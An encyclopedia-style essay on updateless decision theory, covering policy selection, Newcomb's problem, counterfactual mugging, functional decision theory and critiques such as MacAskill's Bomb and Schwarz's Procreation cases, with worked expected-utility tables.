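# Updateless decision theory: choosing policies when others have predicted them

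## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should follow the plan that looked best before it had observed anything. The agent compares whole plans, each covering every situation it might meet, and carries out the best one even if a different action looks better after it has observed something. In most other decision theories, the agent first updates its beliefs on what it observes and then compares the actions available to it. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDT in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Contributors to that forum and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley have produced much of the later work, and some academic philosophers have criticised the theory.

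Updateless decision theory uses the terms of ordinary decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For someone who cares only about money and believes the coin is fair, a bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $4 on tails is worth $3. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it has observed anything. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditioned on an observation, so that possibilities that conflict with the observation drop to zero and the others grow in proportion. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, the policy "carry an umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it at home" assigns the action "carry an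 umbrella" to the observation of a grey sky.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers disagreed about how to calculate expected utility long before Dai wrote, and much of the disagreement concerns a puzzle that Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take that box alone, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The predictor makes its forecast and fills the boxes before the agent chooses.

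*Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a lecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explains how the two camps reason. One-boxers trust the predictor's record, so they expect $1 million from taking only the large box and $1,000 from taking both. Two-boxers answer that the million is either already in the large box or not, and that both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the large box alone.

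Causal decision theory (CDT) is the two-boxers' theory. An agent should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes this as

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. In Newcomb's problem there are two such hypotheses, "the large box is full" and "the large box is empty", and the agent's choice has no influence on which of them is true. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing wins for every p.

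The most prominent rival in the philosophical debate, as Wedgwood notes in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, is evidential decision theory (EDT). Here an agent should choose the action that, taken as evidence, indicates the best expected outcome. The probabilities in the sum are conditional on the action itself:

V(A) = Σ P(outcome | A) · U(outcome)

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Someone who learns that she is about to take one box should be 99% confident that box is full, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000. Two-boxing is worth $11,000, from a 1% chance of the million plus the certain thousand. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

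CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, but both are updateful: an agent that follows either theory conditions on everything it has observed before it evaluates its actions. This makes no difference in the original puzzle, because the agent observes no evidence about the contents of the large box, but it matters a great deal if both boxes are transparent.

### Listing the policies

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would take only that box. An EDT agent that sees the million has already conditioned on the box being full, so it expects $1,000,000 from taking only the large box and $1,001,000 from taking both. It therefore takes both, as a CDT agent does. The predictor can foresee this, so both kinds of agent usually find the large box empty.

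An updateless agent reaches its choice by another route. It lists every policy open to it. For each policy π it works out how things would go in each possible world w, meaning each way the world might be for all the prior settles, and it weights the results by the prior:

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(outcome of π in w)

It then picks the policy with the highest total and performs the action that the policy assigns to its actual observation. It does not use the observation before that last step. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, their totals are as follows.

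| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take one | take both | $990,010 |
| take one | take one | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take one | $10,010 |

So an updateless agent that sees the million in front of it leaves the thousand on the table.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this way of choosing "policy selection". They argue that an agent that picks the best policy can always behave as though it had conditioned on its observations, because "condition on what you see, then do what looks best" is itself a policy it could pick. An agent that always conditions cannot in general imitate the best policy, so policy selection never scores lower when judged by the prior. They add that an agent that follows CDT would pay beforehand to bind its later choices, and that policy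 selection gives it the same behaviour without the binding. Before Dai, as Soares and Fallenstein note, the philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. In 2010, Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's.

The argument is sound, but it would not persuade someone who denies that the prior is the right measure once the agent can see the million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes that position in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He grants that nearly everyone who takes one transparent box leaves with a million and that most who take both leave with $1,000, but he holds that taking both is still rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. His opponents judge a way of behaving by how well the people who behave that way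 do. The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about what the word "rational" should apply to. The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a third reading, which keeps the updateless recommendations but places them outside decision theory proper, as cases where an agent that leaves the thousand behind is cooperating with its past self.

An updateless agent's policy still responds to evidence, even though its prior stays fixed. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that founded the theory, gives an example. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw an agent must state the probability that the next ball is red. It earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to name the proportion of red balls among those left: 1/2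 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. An agent that updated would give the same answers. Updateless and updateful agents choose differently only when something in one possible world depends on how the agent would act in another, and a predictor creates that kind of dependence.

### From single outputs to whole mappings

Dai's 2009 version chose an output for the input received, and did not yet compare whole policies. He asked the reader to imagine being a computer program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return a string Y. The universe is another program, P, which runs S. If S returns Y on input X, then every part of P that runs S or a logically equivalent program on X also receives Y. The agent should choose Y so that P runs the way the agent prefers.

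Since the agent cannot foresee everything a program will do, Dai gave it a "mathematical intuition", a module that supplies probabilities for how P would run given each choice of output. He left the workings of the module open. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the result precisely. Let E stand for a possible history of all the world programs the agent cares about, and M for the mathematical intuition. On receiving X, the agent computes for every possible output Y

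EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and returns the Y with the highest value. This version is now called UDT1. Nowhere does the agent set the probability of a world to zero because X conflicts with it. Worlds in which nothing depends on the agent's response to X simply make no difference to the comparison.

In February 2010 Dai published a counterexample to his own theory. Someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must answer A or B without communicating, and they win a prize only if their answers differ. Suppose the copies run UDT1. To work out what would follow from answering A on input "1", copy 1 needs a belief about the answer on input "2". If it believes the answers will match, either letter loses, and if it believes they will differ, either letter wins. It therefore has no reason to prefer one letter and falls back on a tie-breaking rule, such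 as taking the first in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way, so both answer A and win nothing.

The repaired theory, UDT1.1, has the agent put its input aside and evaluate complete mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation the mathematical intuition now takes a mapping f where it used to take an input and an output:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the best mapping f\* and returns f\*(X). In the copying game there are four mappings, and two of them win: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". These two still tie, but both copies now choose the same one, because nothing in the calculation depends on which number a copy holds. Each copy then applies that mapping to its own number, so their answers differ. This method compares more options than UDT1 does. With ten possible observations and two actions for each, there are 1,024 policies to compare, while UDT1 would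 compare two outputs.

How serious the flaw in UDT1 was depends on what one assumes about the mathematical intuition. Vladimir Slepnev and Abram Demski debated this in the comments on Slepnev's post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. In its test case, an experimenter tells each of two players which of two buttons to press. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing otherwise. Slepnev pictures a UDT1 player as searching for proofs of statements such as "if everyone with my instruction obeys, the payoff is $500". No such proof is available, because the payoff also depends on a player who may have received the other instruction. Demski replied that obeying is plainly better unless one player's obedience makes the other's less likely. But he agreed that in games of this general kind, UDT1 succeeds only by assuming a convenient correlation between the players, and that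 it has no mechanism that would lead it to believe in one. UDT1.1 does not need to assume such a correlation, and "UDT" now usually refers to this version.

### Functional decision theory

In Dai's idea, the agent not only compares policies but also treats its choice as the output of its algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that follows CDT treats the other's move as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation, so it expects 2p + 1 from defecting and 2p from cooperating, and it defects. An updateless agent reasons that one algorithm determines both moves, so it will get 2 if the algorithm returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", and it cooperates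 purely out of self-interest.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, is built around this idea. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed, whether in its own head, in a copy or in a predictor's model of it. Like an updateless agent, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin. To work out consequences, FDT uses a graph of dependencies, borrowed from the study of causation and extended to logical connections, while Dai uses probabilities from the mathematical intuition.

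*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out another difference, which affects behaviour. The formula in the 2017 paper has the agent choose an action for the observations it has actually made, which brings back the flaw of UDT1. The post's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which chance makes one twin a guard and the other an inmate, and each learns its role. If both cooperate, the inmate gets 3 and the guard gets 4. If both defect, the inmate gets −1 and the guard gets 0. An inmate who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the guard with −4, and a guard who defects alone gets 6 and leaves the inmate with −5. A guard that follows the published formula chooses only what guards do, so it treats the inmate's move as independent and defects. The inmate defects for the same reason.

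The answer changes when the agent chooses among policies. Averaged over the two roles, "always cooperate" is worth 3.5, "always defect" is worth −0.5, and defecting in just one of the roles is worth 0.5. An agent that didn't yet know its role would therefore want to be an updateless cooperator. A commenter pointed the post's author to a footnote in the FDT paper that allows the decision function to return a whole policy, and the author accepted that this version handles the game correctly. This version of FDT recommends the same thing as UDT1.1 in the standard examples.

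Both theories depend on a notion that nobody has made fully precise. The formula for EU(π) needs "the outcome of π in w" even for policies the agent will not adopt, and if the agent is a deterministic program, adopting them is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can go wrong when the agent evaluates outcomes by searching for proofs. Take a program that always returns "Low", in a world where the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. One can prove that the program never returns "Medium". Anything follows from a false premise, so one can also prove "if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3", and the search may report Medium as the best choice. They note that this error cannot arise when the program under evaluation is the proof-searching procedure itself. Even so, they found no satisfactory account of such logical counterfactuals, especially for worlds that involve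 chance. Thought experiments about predictors avoid the difficulty by stipulating what the predictor would do in response to each policy.

### Direct payoff and payoff through prediction

We can divide a policy's expected utility into two parts. The direct payoff comes from the agent's actions, given what the predictor has already done. The payoff through prediction arises only because someone predicted how the agent would react. Here is the division for Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time:

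| Policy | Direct payoff | Payoff through prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | $0 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| take both boxes | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The $10,000 in the lower row comes from the one case in a hundred where the predictor wrongly expects a two-boxer to take one box. A CDT agent treats the prediction as fixed and compares only the direct payoffs, so it takes both boxes. An updateless agent takes one box, which gives up $1,000 of direct payoff but gains $980,000 on average through the prediction.

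The division is only for explanation. Dai's formula contains a single sum, and an updateless agent never computes the two parts separately. In Newcomb's problem the parts are easy to separate because the small box is worth $1,000 whatever the large one contains. When the value of an action depends on what the predictor did, the parts have definite sizes only relative to a baseline policy, and a different baseline can give different sizes.

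This division shows the trade-off an updateless agent accepts, which is the main point of dispute about the theory. Ex ante, before any observation, the best policy cannot be worse than the alternatives by the agent's own values, because the agent selected it using those values and its prior. Ex post, once the observation is in, the direct loss can be certain while the compensating gain belongs to a world the agent now knows it isn't in. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, for example, the agent pays a stranger who would have rewarded that policy if a coin had landed the other way. This raises the question of whether an agent that serves the payoff through prediction can end up worse off by its own values, and if so, in which situations.

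It is also unclear whether an updateless agent can learn. In the urn example it behaved as if it had learned, because no one was reacting to what it would have said after other draws. But when predictors reward or punish it for its conduct in worlds it has evidence against, it may have to keep acting for the sake of those worlds no matter how much evidence it gets. How long it does so depends on its prior, which someone had to supply.

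## Paying a stranger because of a coin that landed the other way

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a case in which an updateless agent hands over money even though nothing good will come of it. Omega, a predictor that is always honest and very accurate, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the toss.

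In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov compares the two policies as they look to someone who does not yet know how the coin will land:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays, because its prior gives heads and tails equal weight and the first row has the higher average. The direct payoff of its policy is −$50 (a loss of $100 half the time), and the payoff through prediction is $5,000. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

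This is more demanding than the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent that leaves the thousand dollars still receives a million. Everyone who pays Omega ends up $100 poorer, because Omega asks for money only when the coin has landed on the side that brings no reward.

Nesov also rules out two easy reasons for paying. The offer is unique, so the agent can't pay now in the hope of better luck next time. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega made such offers regularly. The coin is also deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a random toss might land heads in another branch of reality, where another version of the agent collects the $10,000. Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch, so almost no version of the agent collects the money.

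### Wanting to have promised

A CDT agent refuses because paying would only cause it to lose $100. An EDT agent also refuses. It already knows that the coin landed tails, so deciding to pay gives it no evidence about any reward.

Yet either agent would have wanted to commit to paying if it had been told of the game in advance. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party that makes the agent forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and the agent refuses. An agent that has signed will pay, since losing $100 is better than losing $1,000, and Omega will foresee this. The contract raises the agent's expected payoff from $0 to $4,950, so it is worth buying at any price below that. But in the actual case the agent learns of the game too late to sign a contract.

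An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it makes a plan and later wants to drop it, even though it has learned nothing that the plan didn't allow for. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) turns this into a precise test for decision rules. A rule recommends itself if the strategy its followers carry out is among those the rule ranks highest. He sets aside people who expect to forget something, change their values or give in to temptation, since a good rule may well distrust their later choices. EDT still fails the test in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where it ranks "take one box whatever you see" above the strategy its followers carry out. It fails in the mugging for the same reason. Before the toss, EDT assigns a value of $4,950 to the strategy of paying and $0 to the strategy its followers carry out.

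### The High/Low card game

The puzzle may not depend on Omega's strange powers. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game between two ordinary players that they regard as equivalent to the mugging.

Alice draws a card, which is High or Low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. This rule gives Bob a reason to be honest. If he really believes with probability q that the card is High, his expected loss is

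(1 − q) · p² + q · (1 − p)²

which is smallest when p = q. So Bob states what he believes, and Alice wants him to believe that the card is Low. They play only once. Bob sits in the next room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result she could have. But if she is someone who shows Low cards, her silence on a High card gives it away, and Bob says 1. Alice has four policies:

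| Alice's policy | Loss on Low | Loss on High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| never show the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| show only a Low card | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |
| show only a High card | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |
| always show the card | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |

Bob's stated probability averages one half under every policy, so Alice cannot make him lean more towards Low overall. She can only choose how much his answers vary, and because her loss grows with the square of p, she does best when they do not vary at all.

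A Low card corresponds to tails in the mugging. By keeping quiet, Alice gives up a certain 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents with a High card. A CDT or EDT player with a Low card shows it, though before the deal she would have paid for a way to stop herself. People follow Alice's better policy when they answer "no comment" to harmless questions so that the same answer will reveal nothing when a question is dangerous.

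Alice has to hide her card whether it is High or Low only because Bob can work out her policy. If he knew nothing about her and said one half whenever she kept quiet, she would do best to show Low cards and hide High ones, for an average loss of 12.5 cents.

### Two changes in the calculation

An agent that never signed Nesov's contract but wants to behave as if it had must calculate differently. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows what has to change. A causal graph represents a situation as variables joined by arrows, each standing for a direct influence. A mechanised graph adds a second node for every variable, which stands for whatever fixes that variable's probabilities. For the agent's decision D, this node is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. A good predictor responds to D̃, and may have made its prediction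 long before the agent performs D.

In this notation the theories calculate the following quantities, where Obs is what the agent has observed and "do" means setting a variable from outside and tracing only what follows from it:

- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]
- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = o]
- updateless CDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

The last line differs from the first in two ways. The agent chooses a rule where it used to choose an action, and it no longer conditions on its observation. MacDermott and colleagues find that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed itself to act. They show this with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but the mugging makes the point with simpler numbers. Here is how much better or worse paying is than refusing under each combination, if Omega's prediction depends on the agent's rule:

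| | Conditions on tails | Does not condition |
|---|---|---|
| chooses an action | −$100 | −$50 |
| chooses a rule | −$100 | +$4,950 |

An agent counts the $10,000 only if it chooses a rule rather than a single act and does so without conditioning on tails. An agent that chooses a rule after conditioning on tails has given heads a probability of zero. A different rule would have led Omega to a different prediction, but the prediction affects the payout only on heads. An agent that ignores the observation but chooses a single act treats the payment as a loss it takes half the time, with no effect on Omega's prediction, which depends on the rule.

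This is why MacDermott and colleagues prefer "updatelessness" to Soares and Fallenstein's term, "policy selection". If an agent conditions on what it has seen and then selects a policy, it can still behave in every reasonable example like an agent that selects actions.

In their analysis, updateless CDT does not use FDT's idea that one choice determines an algorithm's output wherever it runs. It takes only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, but it still defects against an identical twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because setting its own rule has no physical effect on the twin's. So an agent could pay Omega without the theory of logical counterfactuals that FDT requires and that no one has yet worked out, as long as the prediction physically depends on the agent's rule.

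### Binding oneself

Philosophers had argued about commitments of this kind before the mugging appeared, and some thought a theory could recommend refusal without being at fault. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003; published in *Mind* in 2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend ordinary causal decision theory with a story that contains no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, fast enough that the offers end within a finite time. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden.

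Meacham values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10. If Eve is sure that taking any given piece will not influence her later choices, then taking it is better than declining it, whatever she does about the rest. So she takes them all, gains 1, loses 10, and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had declined every piece. If she could irrevocably bind herself to take the first million pieces and then stop, she would get almost the whole apple and keep her home. Merely resolving to stop there would fail, because one more piece would still look worth taking.

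Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve makes no mistake at any step. They hold that rational people in such situations are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". A causal decision theorist can likewise say that the agent who refuses Omega in the mugging is perfectly rational and merely had no chance to sign a contract.

This defence relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle: a theory's counterintuitive result does not count against it if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle, and considers it as doubtful as an earlier one about mixed acts, in which an agent lets chance pick among its options. Under his alternative, cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never had the opportunity. The theory has causal and evidential versions. It gives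 the updateless answer in the mugging, but it does not include Wei Dai's picture of the agent as an algorithm whose output may appear in several places.

Meacham distinguishes binding oneself to a plan through an extra act, such as signing a contract, from doing so through extra willpower. Someone who follows standard decision theory can get richer through the extra act but not through willpower, because the theory recommends breaking the plan when the moment comes, and anyone who keeps to it has stopped following the theory. Cohesive decision theory and UDT instead recommend keeping the plan.

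### An agent that rewrites itself

A CDT agent might be able to make itself updateless. Suppose it can rewrite its decision procedure, and at noon on Monday it considers which procedure to run from then on. It judges each procedure by the causal effects of adopting it.

If Omega will examine the agent on Tuesday, the rewrite affects what Omega finds. A procedure that pays on tails is then worth $4,950 on average, so the agent installs one. If Omega examined the agent on Sunday, nothing done on Monday can change the prediction, and a procedure that pays would lose $50 on average. By CDT's standard, the best rewrite therefore pays if the prediction was made after noon on Monday and refuses if it was made before. This successor is nicknamed "Son of CDT" in the literature. An updateless agent has no such cutoff, because it considers how a predictor would respond to its policy, regardless of whether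 the predictor has already acted.

Meacham gives an extreme example, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. Binding herself can't influence the forecast, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,000, however well she can bind herself. An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself does better, because she treats committing to one box as evidence that the predictor expected one box, and so she commits.

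She also has a limit, since she takes both boxes if her very first beliefs include knowledge of what they contain. Meacham does not count this as a flaw in EDT, because the agent never expected one-boxing to make her rich. The counterpart in the mugging is an agent that came into existence already certain that the coin had landed tails, and so would never have signed the contract. Under UDT, it should pay only if "prior" means a less informed starting point than the beliefs it began with, and someone then has to specify that starting point.

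### The coin has already landed

Critics of paying object that the heads world does not exist, so no version of the agent is there to receive the money. The $4,950 figure gives heads a weight of one half, even though the agent knows the coin landed tails. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post addressed to readers who would pay, asks where that half comes from. It was the right probability before the agent heard how the coin landed, but Omega has now reported the result, and paying does not make heads any more likely.

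Defenders usually answer by appealing to dynamic consistency. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines Omega appearing and apologising that it would have handed over $10,000, but it predicted a refusal to pay on tails. Anyone hearing this would wish to be the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, the apology and the request for payment are equally likely, so one should want to be that sort of person, which requires paying when asked.

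I think this answer shows less than it seems to.

Counterfactual mugging shows that an agent that updates will disagree with its earlier self, but not that the earlier self was right. A critic can reply that the later self knows more, and that the point of evidence is to change what one does. Some critics add that the question of which policy to adopt is separate from the question of which act is rational.

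Another commenter tries to strengthen the case for paying with an everyday example. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Most readers feel that they owe Bob the $100. But other commenters point out that you will still live next to Bob and may want him to do you more favours. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. The sense of obligation may come from the features that Nesov removed from his thought experiment.

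A symmetric variant is harder for critics of paying to answer. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who pays in both cases is certain to end up with $9,900. A CDT agent treats its response to the other result as fixed, so it refuses in both cases and gets nothing. Bad luck with the coin can't explain this difference. An evidential decision theorist may still get the money without caring about the other side of the coin, because paying on heads is good evidence that one would have paid on tails. If Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, that evidence is weaker, since someone might pay the smaller sum and refuse the larger. The variant shows that updating can lose an agent money whichever way the coin lands, but it doesn't show that the agent has a reason to pay in Nesov's original case,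 where it can gain on only one side of the coin.

An agent can also justify paying without giving any weight to the heads world. Omega might make its prediction by running an exact copy of the agent, and an agent that has just heard "tails" can't tell whether it is that copy. If it is, agreeing to pay may earn the original $10,000, so a copy that cares about the original has an ordinary causal reason to pay. This argument works only if the predictor runs such a copy, so it doesn't cover Alice's case, where she does better on average by keeping quiet even though Bob runs no copy of her.

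### Cooperating with one's past self

The commitment reading from the previous section concedes most of the objection, since it allows that paying may be irrational as a decision made after the coin lands tails. The argument is that, because everyone accepts that committing in advance can be wise, one should make a single general commitment now, before any predictor turns up, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays Omega to carry out an earlier decision, just as a person might get out of bed at the hour they chose the night before.

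This doesn't require the agent to change the past or act on other realities, and it covers Nesov's deterministic coin. An agent that judges its dispositions by what it now knows gives no weight to heads, but a general commitment applies even to games the agent had never thought of. The cutoff date that limits a self-rewriting CDT agent hardly matters for people, because nobody was predicting them in enough detail before they made the commitment.

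But the commitment has to hold when breaking it looks better, so it needs either a binding act or the kind of willpower that standard decision theory cannot endorse. Whether people can manage this when the stakes are high is an empirical question. The person who proposed this reading does not prefer it, and expects that any full justification of updateless choice will involve metaphysics after all.

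It also leaves open what the past self would have promised, which depends on which predictors that self expected to meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a second predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent uses this calculation even after it meets Omega, because No-mega's reward depends on how the agent would respond to Omega. Defenders reply that a predictor so conveniently opposed to Omega deserves a very low prior, and that a predictor that rewards paying Omega is about as likely.

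That reply assumes the agent had considered all these predictors beforehand. UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might face, and Demski and Garrabrant regard this requirement as a serious difficulty for the theory. An agent smaller than the world around it will sometimes have to think of new possibilities that its earlier self made no plan for.

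## Taking the box with the bomb in it

An agent that pays Omega in the counterfactual mugging loses $100. Critics have looked for cases in which an updateless agent gives up much more, even though it can see the better option. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is a mild example. In this problem, the predictor considers only how the agent would respond to seeing the million.

The updateless policy is to leave the thousand behind only when the large box is full. Ex ante, this is the best policy as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time. Ex post, it costs the agent $1,000 when the box is full, because the million will stay there whatever the agent does. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, 99 out of 100 agents with this policy give up the thousand, but each of them still gets a million, so the policy does not seem very frightening.

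### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) describes a case in which the loss is extremely rare but terrible. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. If she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion predictions.

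The agent can see a bomb in Left. In a note, the predictor explains that she put it there because she predicted the agent would take Right. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and knows that nobody will ever predict its actions again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, and so does UDT, if the prediction was about what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. To see why, let ε be the predictor's error rate and D the cost of this death to the agent, in dollars. Two policies matter:

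- take Left even if there is a bomb in it: expected cost ε × D
- take Left unless there is a bomb in it, and otherwise pay for Right: expected cost (1 − ε) × $100

Taking Left regardless is the better policy ex ante if D is less than $100 × (1 − ε)/ε. This break-even cost rises quickly as the predictor improves:

| Predictor's error rate | Break-even cost of death |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 |
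| 1 in 1,000,000 | about $100 million |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about $10²⁶ |

The last figure is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. An agent that values its life at $10 million saves $100 by adopting the dangerous policy, and its expected loss from the bomb is far less than a trillionth of a cent. People accept much greater risks when they drive to a cheaper shop. Only an agent that counts its death as infinitely bad would refuse the risk no matter how accurate the predictor was.

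Once the bomb is in Left, taking Left kills the agent and taking Right costs it $100. If the agent values its life at $10 million, taking Left leaves it $9,999,900 worse off than taking Right.

### What the simulated agent saw

A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that the updateless recommendation depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the agent's response to a visible bomb had no influence on the prediction. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and pay for Right when Left holds a bomb, at an expected cost of ε × $100. An updateless agent that sees the bomb concludes that the predictor made one of her rare mistakes and pays the $100.

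The note complicates the problem in the same way. An agent that might find no note, a note with a prediction of Left, or a note with a prediction of Right has eight policies to compare, even ignoring whether it sees a bomb. Its response to this note matters ex ante only if the predictor considered how it would respond to such a note.

The objection works only if the simulated agent also saw the bomb. The commenter thinks this version succeeds against UDT as a theory for human beings. If the simulation is detailed enough, a person looking at the bomb can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right. Left will burn her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. UDT cannot represent her values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the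 world and cannot mark one person in a history as "me".

Another commenter replied that even this selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter agreed, but noted that she had not done so, and had no answer to her taking Right unless someone could show that such selfish values are mistaken. On this view, the difficulty is less pressing for artificial agents, since their designers have no reason to give them such values. As in the mugging, the argument for accepting the loss relies on a commitment the agent never made.

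### A miserable life

Defenders of FDT can reply to Bomb that the disaster almost never happens, but they can't say this about Schwarz's Procreation case, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he is certain that having them would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, his father would probably have had no children, and the man would not exist. Since he would rather exist in misery than not exist, FDT recommends that he have children.

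Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to the man, a miserable life 40 and a happy childless life 100. Let q be the probability that his father's choice came from the same procedure as his own, and assume that otherwise his father would have had him. If the procedure recommends having children, the man exists and is miserable, which is worth 40. If it recommends staying childless, he exists with probability 1 − q, which is worth 100 × (1 − q). Having children is better when q is above 60%. A CDT agent treats its own existence as settled, compares 100 with 40, and stays childless.

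Several commenters on Schwarz's post argued that the case cannot arise. If each father reasoned as his son does, the chain must go back to a first ancestor whose existence did not depend on a parent following FDT. That ancestor had no reason to accept a miserable life, so he had no children. Another commenter added that the son's existence depended on the father's choice but the father's did not depend on the son's, so their decisions cannot have been the same. Schwarz answered that the man in his story only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. The man may be wrong about this, and CDT and EDT can both analyse his situation without paradox.

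Others call Procreation unfair because a CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT agent, as it sees the choice, has only a bad life or none. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* records an exchange about this between a critic of FDT and a defender who writes as Heighn. The critic holds that the miserable agents could have done better by following CDT. Heighn objects that the agents were choosing whether to procreate, not which theory to follow.

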